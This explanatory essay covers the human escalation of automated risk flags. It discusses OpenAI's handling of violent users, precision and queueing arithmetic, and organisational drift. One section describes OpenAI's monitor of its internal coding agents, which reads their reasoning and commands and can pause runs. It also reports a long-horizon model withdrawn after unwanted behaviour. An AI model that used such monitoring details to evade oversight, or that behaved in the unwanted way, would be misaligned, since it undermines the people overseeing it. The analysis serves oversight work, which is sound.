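# Human escalation of automated risk flags and why informal procedures fail

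## Automated risk flags and the human steps that follow them

An automated risk flag, or alert, is a signal from a software system that a case may be dangerous and needs attention. Hospitals flag patients who may be deteriorating, banks flag payments that may be laundered money, and some child welfare agencies score reports of neglect for the risk to the child. More recently, OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has begun flagging users who seem to be planning violence. It also flags the conduct of its own AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision.

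An automated flag prevents harm only if someone acts on it. A reviewer has to open the case and judge it, but often lacks the authority to act and must pass it to someone who has it. Escalation means passing a case to someone with more expertise or authority. When the case goes outside the organisation, to the police or a regulator, the escalation is called a referral. Even when a detector is right about a case, the harm can still happen if any of these human steps fails.

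### The chain, one step at a time

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that analyses head CT scans for bleeding in the brain. This detector marks suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage. A probability of 0.7, for example, already leaves out the patient's history, the doctor's reason for ordering the scan and whatever the nurse noticed at the bedside.

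The score then becomes a flag if it reaches a set threshold. Developers or managers choose this threshold, usually long before the patient arrives, and the right setting depends heavily on how rare the danger is. A flag alone doesn't show the score. Unless the software ranks the flagged scans, one that barely reached the threshold is grouped with one that almost certainly shows a bleed.

Flagged cases wait in a queue, and nobody acts on them while they are there. How long they wait depends on staffing and on whether a specific person is assigned to clear the queue during a given shift.

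Triage is the first human step, in which someone sorts flags into those to dismiss and those to examine further. It tends to be quick, and the person doing it may see only the fragment that set off the detector. Review is slower, and the reviewer reads the material around the fragment. In the CT example, a radiologist or an emergency clinician does this. A careful reviewer learns things that are hard to write down, such as a change of tone over several days or a detail that seems out of place.

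The reviewer then has to summarize all of that to escalate the case. The person who decides (a senior radiologist, a duty manager, a company lawyer) may read the summary without opening the case. If the summary follows a form, any information the form has no box for will probably be left out. Yet another person, who knows even less, may have to act on the decision. For example, a police officer at a front door has only the information in the referral.

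The last step is feedback, in which the people who maintain the detector learn how its flags turned out and adjust it. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of work systemic oversight and give the example of a designer who monitors a model for performance drift over many tasks and eventually retrains it. Feedback is hard to get. If a reviewer dismisses a case and no incident follows, nobody learns whether the reviewer was right or a dangerous person changed his mind. If an incident does follow, somebody still has to connect it to a flag that a colleague closed months earlier.

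### Three ways to lose a dangerous case after the flag

A detector can fail to flag a dangerous case. Even when it does flag one, the response can still fail in three ways.

An automated risk flag can fail because nobody looks at it. It sits in a queue, or arrives in an inbox that no one in particular owns, and the log later shows an unopened alert. More reviewers would help here, as would fewer false alarms.

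A reviewer may look at a flag but not escalate it. They may have misread the case, or read it correctly but decided that it fell short of the criteria or was not worth troubling a senior colleague about. This leaves a closed case, perhaps with a reason attached. Training or a clearer rule about what must be escalated might help, but extra staff would do little.

Sometimes reviewers escalate a case and the people with authority decide not to act. Unanswered requests belong in this category too, because silence has the same effect as a refusal. A better detector or a bigger review team wouldn't help at this point, because the case has already been flagged and escalated. The outcome depends on the criterion the decision-makers applied and how well anyone could argue with them.

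When leaders decline to report a flagged user, it is difficult to tell at the time whether they are right. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, about a teenager in Texas who role-played detailed school shootings with ChatGPT. Employees debated reporting him, and OpenAI's leaders decided against contacting the authorities. As far as those employees know, he has not committed any violence. The leaders also declined to report a user who months later allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and only the later events distinguish the two cases.

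### Written procedure, informal practice and override

A written procedure sets out who must do what, and by when, after a flag. Informal practice is what staff actually do, by habit, precedent or conversation, whether or not it follows the written procedure. The two can match for years. An override is a human decision not to do what the flag or the procedure requires.

The radiologist is there partly to overrule the scanning tool when it is wrong, so overriding is not a fault in itself. Gaube and colleagues treat the choice of whether to override as an ordinary part of catching errors. An override differs from informal practice in that somebody made a decision. A reviewer who is required to escalate every explicit threat, but closes one because she recognises song lyrics, has overridden the rule and can explain why. If her team has always closed threats from accounts with no earlier violations,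 and new reviewers pick up the habit from old ones, no one may ever have decided that those threats should be closed.

The framework of Gaube and colleagues requires oversight to be deliberate, which means an organisation must designate particular people, train them and give them a place in its structure. They add that a person can intervene only if they understand that action is needed and have the control to carry it out. In an escalation chain, the understanding and the control usually sit with different people. For example, the reviewer who has read the conversation must rely on an executive who hasn't read it to call the police. Escalation exists to bring the two together, and if it fails, the organisation does nothing even though someone in it knows that action is needed.

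### Flags about people: from ChatGPT to the police

In August 2025, OpenAI described how it handled users planning to harm others in *Helping people when they need it most*. When its systems detected such users, they sent the conversations to a small team that was trained on the company's usage policies and could ban accounts. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company "may refer" the case to law enforcement. It was not referring self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy.

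OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026. The detectors it describes include classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. An earlier document on user safety (OpenAI, 2025) states that the company's classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. Trained reviewers then read the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss it, give it low priority, find a violation, or send it on for more detailed human review. A user who commits a bannable offence loses the account and can appeal.

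Only cases with signs of serious real-world harm go on to a deeper investigation, which rates the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. The company now says it will "notify" the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others, which is firmer than its 2025 wording, "may refer". It also calls its referral criteria flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a means and a time in the chat. That seems sensible, though flexible criteria leave more to the habits of whoever applies them.

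Experts in OpenAI's legal team make the final decision on referrals, according to testimony reported in HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. Brian Fishman, the company's head of strategic risks policy, was testifying at a British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls in 2024. He gave the threshold as credible and imminent planning. According to Mint's account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal had earlier met to work out the referral criteria from around ten cases. The investigators wanted to refer far more often than they did, and the legal team argued for more privacy. If the account is accurate, staff were shaping the rule through precedent and argument at that stage.

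Law enforcement referrals have apparently risen sharply. Mint puts the earlier rate at roughly 15 to 30 a year. OpenAI reported more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company supplied no baseline. That quarterly pace would amount to about 800 a year, or 27 to 53 times Mint's unofficial figure. Some of the increase could come from a lower threshold, since OpenAI wrote in a letter to a Canadian minister after the Tumbler Ridge shooting that it had changed its referral protocol over the preceding months. But better detection, heavier use of ChatGPT or more actual planning would also raise the number, and the count alone is not enough to separate these causes.

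Other parts of the escalation process remain unclear. In 2025, heise online asked OpenAI whether it scans every conversation and had received no answer when it published *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. The article also asks whether a referral would go to police where the user lives or where OpenAI has its headquarters, since the company may not know the user's location. Neither of OpenAI's two statements gives a time limit for review. OpenAI may publish more figures in its first Community Safety Report, which Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* says is planned for early 2027.

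### Flags about an AI system's own conduct

A flag can also concern the software itself. OpenAI's employees use AI agents to write code, and these agents have access to some of the company's internal systems. In 2026 the company described a monitor that checks whether the agents follow the user's intent and the company's security rules. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (Shapiro, 2026) describes the monitor as an AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that processes the full record of a session, including the agent's written reasoning and every command it ran. The model assigns a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end. Anomalies go automatically to people on two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation.

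The monitor covers more than 99.9% of traffic, and most of the rest is on custom or local set-ups. Over about five months it checked tens of millions of sessions. Around 1,000 drew a moderate-severity alert and went to human review, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports the same figures. That is about seven a day, few enough for a team to read properly. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system, and none reached the highest severity level.

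OpenAI also compared the monitor's flags with reports from its employees. The monitor flagged every session that staff had separately reported, plus others that they had not, so it probably does not miss what a person would notice. The comparison does not cover cases that both missed, and Shapiro reports that OpenAI acknowledges it cannot yet confidently estimate the number of missed cases in real traffic.

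This monitor alerts people only after the agent has finished, but a later version can alert them during the run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company withdrew from internal use after unwanted behaviour and then restored with new safeguards. The new monitor follows the whole run as it unfolds and can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

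The reviewer here is therefore the person who gave the agent the job, who has the most context and also the strongest wish to see the job finished. OpenAI did not describe a second reviewer for the decision to continue. It wrote that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been tuning the system to cut unnecessary interruptions, so the results of the last step in the chain are used to adjust the threshold.

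Nearly everything known about both pipelines comes from OpenAI. Outside checks have begun but are limited. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, worked inside the company in a pilot to assess its safety systems, and that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

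### Why keep a person in the chain at all

People can drop a case at many points, but OpenAI says it doesn't let the detector act alone because automated systems may pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. A description of a shooting, for example, can come from a novelist, a frightened pupil or someone planning one.

Accountability is another reason for human review. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. Unlike a score, a person can give reasons for a decision and answer for it. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation may make a reviewer responsible for preventing harm without providing the means to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control. They also note that human overseers can introduce their own errors and biases, so adding a person does not automatically make a system safer.

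False alarms matter most when the action they trigger is hard to undo. Mint reports that OpenAI argued for restraint because police turning up unannounced can distress a young person and their family. Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, described public anger at the news that the company might report users at all. The authorities can also handle only so many referrals. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports that Alexander Rawle, YouTube's head of UK public policy, told the Southport Inquiry that the authorities would be "inundated" if the platform referred every item of hate speech it removed. The inquiry's barrister was openly sceptical. However, Rawle was describing referral without the sorting that triage and review are meant to provide.

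The argument for waiting for human review is much weaker when an action does little harm and can be reversed. Pausing a coding agent delays its user a little, so OpenAI lets the monitor pause the agent before a person judges the case. A banned user can appeal. But a police visit to the wrong house cannot be undone, so a person has to review the case before anyone sends the police, even though this adds delay and more chances for the case to get lost.

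## The arithmetic of rare events, thresholds and reviewer time

So few people are planning violence that even a very good detector, with a tiny error rate among everyone else, will produce far more false flags than true ones. Reviewers, decision-makers and the police all have to work with that mixture.

### Precision when danger is rare

Precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly dangerous, depends on three rates. The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous before any flag. The detection rate is the share of dangerous cases that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The formula is:

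precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Precision is the number of true flags divided by the total number of flags. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives a medical example. If 1% of women have breast cancer, and mammograms detect 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 10% of healthy women, only about 7% of the women who test positive once have cancer.

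In an invented example, a chatbot company has 10 million accounts, 10 of which belong to people planning violence. Its detector flags 90% of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the rest. Even with this excellent false-alarm rate, it produces 9 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is only 0.9%.

The same calculation is easier with odds. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) divides the detection rate by the false-alarm rate to get a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a dangerous case is to be flagged than a harmless one. Multiplying the odds of danger before a flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. In the invented example, the ratio is 9,000 and the starting odds are about 1 to a million, so the odds after a flag are about 9 to 1,000. For half the flags to be right, the ratio would have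 to be about a million.

Real tools for predicting violence are much weaker than the invented one. Pollanen estimated from published evidence that the risk scores US courts use when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial have likelihood ratios between about 2 and 6. If 3% of released defendants are re-arrested for a violent felony, a tool needs a ratio of about 32 for its "high risk" label to be right half the time. With a ratio of 4, the label is right about one time in nine. Violence is also far more common among defendants than among chatbot users.

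Computer security has the same problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites a measurement from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

Adjusting the scores has limited benefit. Pollanen proves that rescaling a score so that its probabilities match reality leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged, because the cases stay in the same order. Raising the threshold removes false flags, but it eventually removes true ones too. A mathematical model in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that precision can level off as a result.

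Laboratory results can also be misleading because test sets contain far more misuse than real traffic does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that a score that depends on precision reveals little about how a monitor will perform in use. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another, assuming that nothing else about the cases differs. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless accounts gives an account a 0.99 probability of being dangerous. If only one account in a million is dangerous, the correct probability is about 1 in 10,000.

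Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for ChatGPT. Rijo notes that the company did not say how many users or conversations its police referrals came from, or how many of those referrals led to arrests or charges.

### Losses multiply down the chain

In the invented example, reviewers pass on 80% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones. The person who decides then refers 30% of the true cases to the police.

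| Stage | Dangerous accounts | Harmless accounts | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Escalated by reviewers | 7.2 | 20 | 26% |
| Referred to the police | 2.2 | depends on the decision-maker | unknown |

The reviewers do very well here, raising the share of dangerous cases from under 1% to about a quarter. But the chance that a dangerous user's case passes all three steps and reaches the police is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216, so the police hear about roughly 2 of the original 10 dangerous users.

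Improving the weakest step helps most. A perfect detector would raise the number of dangerous users referred from 2.2 to only 2.4, perfect reviewers would raise it to 2.7, and a decision-maker who referred every true case would raise it to 7.2. Even increasing the decision-maker's referral rate from 30% to 40% would add 0.7 of a user, about three times what a perfect detector would add.

The decision-maker can't tell which of the 27 escalated cases are dangerous, so referring more of them will probably mean more police visits to harmless people. If a better detector cut false alarms to 1 in 100,000, reviewers working at the same rates would escalate 2 harmless cases along with the 7 dangerous ones. The detector would catch no more dangerous users than before, but a decision-maker who knew that most escalated cases were real might well refer more of them.

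Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one describes the cases that reach that step. A company might instead test its detector, reviewers and managers separately on the same set of dangerous cases. If they all miss the same hard cases, the chain could refer as many as 3 in 10, the limit set by the weakest step. If the managers would refer only cases that the detector or reviewers had missed, the chain could refer none.

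Correlated errors do more damage among the false flags. A reviewer reads the same alarming passage that set off the detector, and both may misclassify a short story about a shooting. The example's 2% would be too low if the company had measured it on ordinary accounts. If reviewers passed on 10% of the false flags, the decision-maker would receive 100 harmless cases along with the 7 dangerous ones, and only about 7% of the escalated cases would be dangerous.

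Backups also help less when their errors are correlated. Suppose a second reviewer reads every flag and either reviewer can escalate it. If each independently misses 20% of dangerous cases, together they miss 4%, but if they miss the same cases, they still miss 20%. The same is true of repeated flags. A dangerous user who went through the whole chain three times, with an independent 21.6% chance of referral each time, would have a 52% chance of being referred at least once. If the same team closes each new case because it closed the last one, the overall chance stays close to 21.6%.

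### How likely must harm be before a referral?

Whether a decision-maker refers too few cases depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a user will do serious harm, C_false how bad it is to refer a harmless user, and C_missed how bad it is to fail to refer a dangerous one.

Referring the user has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, since it is a mistake only if the user is harmless. Not referring has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Referral is the cheaper choice when p × C_missed is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

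refer when p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) sets out this derivation, which builds on Elkan's work. Applying it often means acting on a suspicion that is probably wrong, as in Elkan's example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

Suppose a false referral does 1 unit of harm and a missed attacker does 99. Referral is then justified when the chance that a user is an attacker exceeds 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. In the invented example, that chance is 0.9% for a raw flag, just below the threshold, and averages 26% for an escalated case. If the decision-maker can't tell the 27 escalated cases apart, referring them all does the least harm. The false referrals would do 20 units of harm. Referring only 30% of the attackers would do about 499 units, even with no false referrals,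 because about 5 attackers would go unreported.

The same costs can be used to estimate the value of human review. Without it, the company could refer all 1,009 flagged users at a cost of 1,000 units or refer none at a cost of 891. If reviewers check the flags and the company refers every case they escalate, the cost falls to about 198, most of it from the 1.8 dangerous users whom reviewers wrongly clear.

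A rule that requires imminent danger is much stricter than a 1% threshold. When OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge user's account in June 2025 without telling the police, its threshold was "credible and imminent planning", according to its letter to the Canadian government. It has since loosened its criteria. Neither version specifies a probability, but legal standards of proof give some idea of what it might be. Pollanen cites a survey in which US federal judges put "clear and convincing" evidence at about 75% on average. A 75% threshold minimizes expected harm only if a false referral is three times as bad as a missed attack. At 50%, the two mistakes would have to be equally bad. Few people would accept either ratio for a mass shooting, though they might for a threatened punch.

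Imminence also concerns timing, which the formula leaves out. A user with a 5% chance of attacking someone within a year is well over the 1% threshold, but any attack may be far off. Waiting can be reasonable, since plans often come to nothing and the police may have little to act on. However, it makes sense only if someone keeps watching the user, and a company that has banned the account can no longer see what the user writes there.

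Elkan warns that people often mistakenly measure costs from different starting points. Here, C_missed should be the harm that a referral would have prevented, which is less than the full harm of the attack if the police sometimes fail to stop it. If they would stop only half the attacks, the ratio changes from 1:99 to 1:49.5 and the threshold rises to about 2%.

C_false may be far larger than the distress of an unexpected visit. Rijo relays a report that OpenAI passed information to the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI forwarded the information to Brazil, where the farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The referral may have saved the child, but if the farmer is innocent, it did him serious harm.

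The threshold also relies on accurate probabilities. Ling and Sheng describe an alternative method that ranks past cases and finds the cut-off that would have produced the lowest total cost. But a company with 10 dangerous accounts in 10 million has very few past cases to learn from. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of five could easily put a user on the wrong side of a 1% threshold.

Comparing total harms and benefits also leaves out people's rights. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) examines the screening of air passengers' records in Europe and argues that even extremely accurate mass screening will wrongly flag many people, exposing them to violations of their rights to privacy, non-discrimination and a judicial remedy. A harmless passenger could object to that treatment even if the screening did more good than harm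 overall.

False flags may also fall mostly on particular groups. In Pollanen's numerical illustration, two groups have the same rate of violence, but heavier policing leaves harmless members of one group with more recorded "risk factors", so precision is 64% in the less policed group and 11% in the other. Chatbot users who write violent fiction might also be falsely flagged more often than others.

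Referrals can also affect users the company never flags. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that reporting duties for chatbots would encourage companies to watch users more closely, and that the same standards would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents. Some people might stop confiding in a chatbot, including people it could have talked out of violence. And if many companies report at a low threshold, the police may overlook serious cases among the many reports. A formula that treats one user at a time leaves out these effects, so the 1% figure is better read as a reason to question a very strict rule than as a policy to adopt.

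### Why queues fail suddenly

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that operators usually set a monitor's threshold according to how much their staff can review, rather than to meet a target for precision. It describes one experimental set-up for AI agents in which people could review 2% of the activity. Reviewing 2% of 10 million accounts would mean 200,000 reviews.

Suppose the 1,009 flags in the invented example arrive every week, and the team can review 1,100 a week on average, so it seems to have 8% of its time to spare. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from a flag's arrival to the end of its review is 1 / (capacity − arrivals), which here is 1/91 of a week, or about 1.8 hours.

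If arrivals rise by 8%, to 1,090, the average becomes 1/10 of a week, or about 17 hours. At 1,100 or more, the backlog has no stable level. With 1,200 arrivals a week, it grows by about 100 flags a week and passes 5,000 within a year.

A small rise in the false-alarm rate is enough to cause this. If the detector's rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000, the team receives about 1,109 flags a week and can never catch up. A news event that gets many users talking about a shooting could raise the rate this much, as could a small change to the detector.

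Waits grow steeply when reviewers have little spare capacity because flags don't arrive evenly. Reviewers can't save unused time from quiet spells for busy ones, so the next busy spell begins before they have cleared the backlog from the last.

The model makes several assumptions:

- Flags arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate.
- Review times vary at random around a fixed average, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution.
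- The team works like a single reviewer, day and night, and takes flags in order of arrival.
- No flag leaves the queue until someone has reviewed it.

Few teams fit the simple model. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula that allows for any spread of review times. It multiplies the average review time, a measure of how much review times vary, and the share of capacity in use divided by the share that is spare. If most flags take a few minutes but some take a day, so that the standard deviation of review times is twice the average, flags wait two and a half times as long before review as in the simple model. Bursts of flags lengthen the wait further.

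Bartolucci and Vivo also show that overloaded reviewers have good reason to check less. Each minute on one task delays all the others, so the best response in their model is to let more low-risk and medium-risk work through unchecked and spend less time on the rest. Their model is about people who check AI-generated work, but a team with a backlog of flags faces the same pressure. Reviewers in the example escalate 80% of dangerous cases, but that share could fall as the queue grows, especially since people already tend to overlook rare targets.

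Reviewers may also give up on the queue. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) reports that reviewers who received thousands of alerts a day stopped using the alerts and went back to inspecting the data by hand. They also couldn't tell whether a set of uninteresting alerts meant a calm day or a badly chosen threshold.

An organisation can limit how much work reviewers take on, and some banks have capped their alerts. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) explains that a cap on reviewing time protects reviewers from overload, but the backlog and the delay still grow if more work enters the queue than they can finish. The organisation must also limit what enters, for example by raising the threshold. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) presents a model of content moderation in which the filter's threshold and the number of reviewers together determine each reviewer's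 load.

Some detectors have no threshold strict enough to keep the number of flags within what reviewers can handle. If a detector scores accounts from 1 to 10 and gives the top score to 0.02% of harmless ones, even the strictest setting produces about 2,000 false flags from 10 million accounts. A team that can review 1,100 would need finer scores or more staff. OpenAI promised in its letter to periodically reassess the thresholds its systems use to detect potential violence, and if it lowers them, it will need more reviewing time.

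### Which flags to review first

When reviewers can't get to every flag, the order in which they review them matters. If they work in order of arrival, the case of a user who may attack tonight can wait behind hundreds of false alarms. They could sort by risk score instead, but a score doesn't show them what is wrong with a case.

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated both kinds of help for officials who check benefits under SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors are at least 6% of benefits will have to cover part of the programme's cost. States can reduce errors by having experienced staff check cases before the money goes out, but no state has enough staff to check every case.

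The simulation used federal audit records from 2024, which show where the errors in each sampled case really were. It compared three ways to direct the checks:

- **Risk scores alone.** A statistical model ranks cases by their chance of containing an error, and reviewers search chosen parts of each case, such as earned income. Each part takes 10 minutes, and the search has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.
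- **AI flags alone.** An AI system points to a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. Checking it takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time.
- **Both together.** Reviewers check the AI flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases without flags in order of risk.

Twenty-seven jurisdictions started at or above the 6% limit. The combined method brought 26 of them below it, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the combined method and risk scores succeeded, risk scores typically took about seven times as much reviewer time. AI flags alone often failed to bring jurisdictions below the limit because they couldn't reveal something that left no trace in the file, such as a job the applicant never mentioned.

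Even when Chohlas-Wood gave the risk model perfect knowledge of which cases contained errors, ranking cases by risk still typically cost three times as much as the combined method, because reviewers had to search each case for the problem. This suggests that a flag should show the reviewer the passage that caused it as well as a score.

The size of the advantage depends on the assumptions, though. Chohlas-Wood generated the flags from the audit records, and no AI system read a real case file. The assumptions were that the AI would catch 80% of detectable errors, each independently of the others, and that 80% of its flags would be right. When ordinary searches corrected errors 80% of the time instead of 50%, the cost ratio fell from about 7 to 2.8.

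Payment errors are also far more common than planned attacks. A reviewer who spends 5 minutes on each flag finds a real error about every 6 minutes at 80% precision. At the 0.9% precision of the invented chatbot example, the same reviewer would need more than 9 hours to find each dangerous user. The simulation also measured labour costs and included no penalty for reaching an urgent case late.

Under the combined method, reviewers who had checked the flags in a case didn't search the rest of it, a weakness that could matter just as much for dangerous users. When Chohlas-Wood lowered reviewers' success at correcting flagged errors from 80% to 60%, the method reached 24 jurisdictions instead of 26. Lowering the AI's detection rate by the same amount reduced the total by only one, because a case without a flag could still get an ordinary search. Ordering reviews by case risk throughout, and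 letting reviewers search the unflagged parts of flagged cases, reached all 27 jurisdictions but usually cost more.

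## Why informal practice replaces written procedure

The calculations above assumed that reviewers' escalation rates stay fixed at 80% for dangerous cases and 2% for harmless ones. Real teams change how they work, often without anyone rewriting the rules. Accident researchers have spent decades trying to explain why. Few of them had automated flags in mind, but much of what they describe could happen in a team that reviews alerts.

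### Pressure to save time and money

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen thought that nobody really follows procedures to the letter. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains that the person who writes a rule usually considers one task in isolation, while the worker has several under way at once. Civil servants can go on strike by doing exactly what the rules require, and even nuclear plant operators, whose work is tightly constrained, repeatedly modify their instructions.

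Rasmussen pictured daily work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt past the first, the workload becomes unbearable past the second, and the work becomes unsafe past the third. Workers constantly try small variations in how they do things. Managers favour the cheaper variations and workers favour the easier ones, so practice moves away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while someone keeps them going.

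Nobody notices this movement if the organisation has several layers of protection, because when one layer weakens the others still prevent an accident. Rasmussen's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Different people made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, docking and crew schedules, each trying to save time or money in their own part of the business. None of them could see how much of the safety margin the others had used. Rasmussen found the same pattern in court reports on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl.

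Both of Rasmussen's pressures apply to flag review. Closing a flag is quicker than escalating it, and in the invented chatbot example, where 9 of 1,009 flags are real, a reviewer who closes a flag without reading it is right 99% of the time. The layers of review can also weaken together. Reviewers may skim because they expect a senior colleague to look at anything serious, while the senior colleague trusts the summary, assuming a reviewer has read the case.

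The computer simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift that Rasmussen described. This is a useful check that his argument is internally consistent, but it is not evidence that real organisations behave this way, because the modellers built his assumptions into the simulation.

### Teams that drift apart

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had mistaken the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. A US radar plane, known as an AWACS, was in the air to provide warning and control. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the aircraft it was there to help included the Black Hawks. But the AWACS crew believed that controlling the army's helicopters was not their job, according to the encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown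 incident*. One officer told investigators that no one was responsible for tracking the helicopters.

Scott Snook, an army officer who studied organisations, used this incident to develop the idea of practical drift in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). Practical drift is the slow movement of daily practice away from written procedure, and Snook's explanation for it has four stages:

1. Planners write rules for a system in which every group depends closely on the others.
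2. Once operations begin, the groups rarely need one another that much, and the full rules seem excessive.
3. Each group adjusts the rules to suit its own work. The army helicopters, for example, had got used to staying on a different radio frequency from the fighters.
4. An unusual event suddenly makes the groups depend on one another, and each of them assumes that the others still follow the original rules.

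Rasmussen's theory is about pressure, whereas Snook's is mostly about teams working separately. A company's reviewers, lawyers and security staff could each have habits that work well for months but cause trouble when a single case needs all of them within an hour. Auditing each team separately probably wouldn't reveal the problem, though a joint drill might.

Snook's evidence is the very large official record of one incident. That is enough to show how drift can lead to a disaster, but not how often it does.

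### Standards that move while the rules stay the same

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its seven astronauts, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. A presidential commission criticised managers at NASA, the US space agency, and the public came to believe that they had broken safety rules to stay on schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan believed this too until she studied NASA's original records.

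*Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) summarises the findings of Vaughan's 1996 book on the Challenger launch decision for people who fight wildfires. She concluded that NASA's managers had complied with all the agency's rules for launch decisions, but that the amount of damage they considered acceptable had changed over the years.

Engineers originally expected no damage to the O-rings. When some appeared, they analysed it, decided that a second O-ring would back up the first, and officially accepted the risk. Vaughan considers this first acceptance the critical decision, because it became the basis for judging later flights. Each further step was small and seemed reasonable. The engineers who objected to launching Challenger had themselves recommended the earlier flights.

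Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. A group sees evidence of danger, examines it and reclassifies it as acceptable, until the group no longer sees it as a deviation.

The warnings were easy to discount. After a flight with damage, several might return with none. The worst damage up to that point followed a run of very cold nights in January 1985, but engineers had no proof that the cold caused it and didn't expect such weather again. By the middle of 1985, the O-rings were eroding on every flight, and the engineers took this regularity as a sign that they understood the problem.

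Reviewers could discount flags in much the same way. They may dismiss a flag because the user's earlier flags came to nothing, because a worrying pattern has appeared only once, or because that type of flag arrives every day and now seems normal.

Vaughan's account is more troubling than Snook's for anyone hoping to solve the problem by enforcing the written rule. A company could pass an audit of its escalation procedure even though its reviewers now interpret "credible threat" much more narrowly than they did a year ago. Comparing this month's decisions with last month's would show almost no change, so to detect the shift, the company would have to compare current decisions with the cases it had in mind when it wrote the rule.

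### Why people who see the danger stay quiet

On the night before the Challenger launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold weather by teleconference. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged the engineers' analysis, which was inconsistent and hurriedly prepared. The Thiokol staff then left the line to talk privately, and four of their managers reversed the recommendation.

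When a NASA manager asked whether anyone had anything more to say, nobody spoke. The engineers still objected, but people at the other sites couldn't tell. The engineers didn't know that during the break a senior NASA manager had been listing the people he would have to call to stop the launch. Vaughan also found that some participants with useful information kept quiet because of their rank and the rules about who could speak.

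The missing element was psychological safety, which the Harvard organisational researcher Amy Edmondson defines as a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a decision. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, she found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for example by asking for help and discussing errors. An earlier study of hospital nursing teams had found, unexpectedly, that better-led teams recorded more medication errors. Edmondson's explanation was that their members were more willing to report errors. If she is right, a team that escalates very few cases may have few dangerous cases, or it may have reviewers who are afraid to bother anyone.

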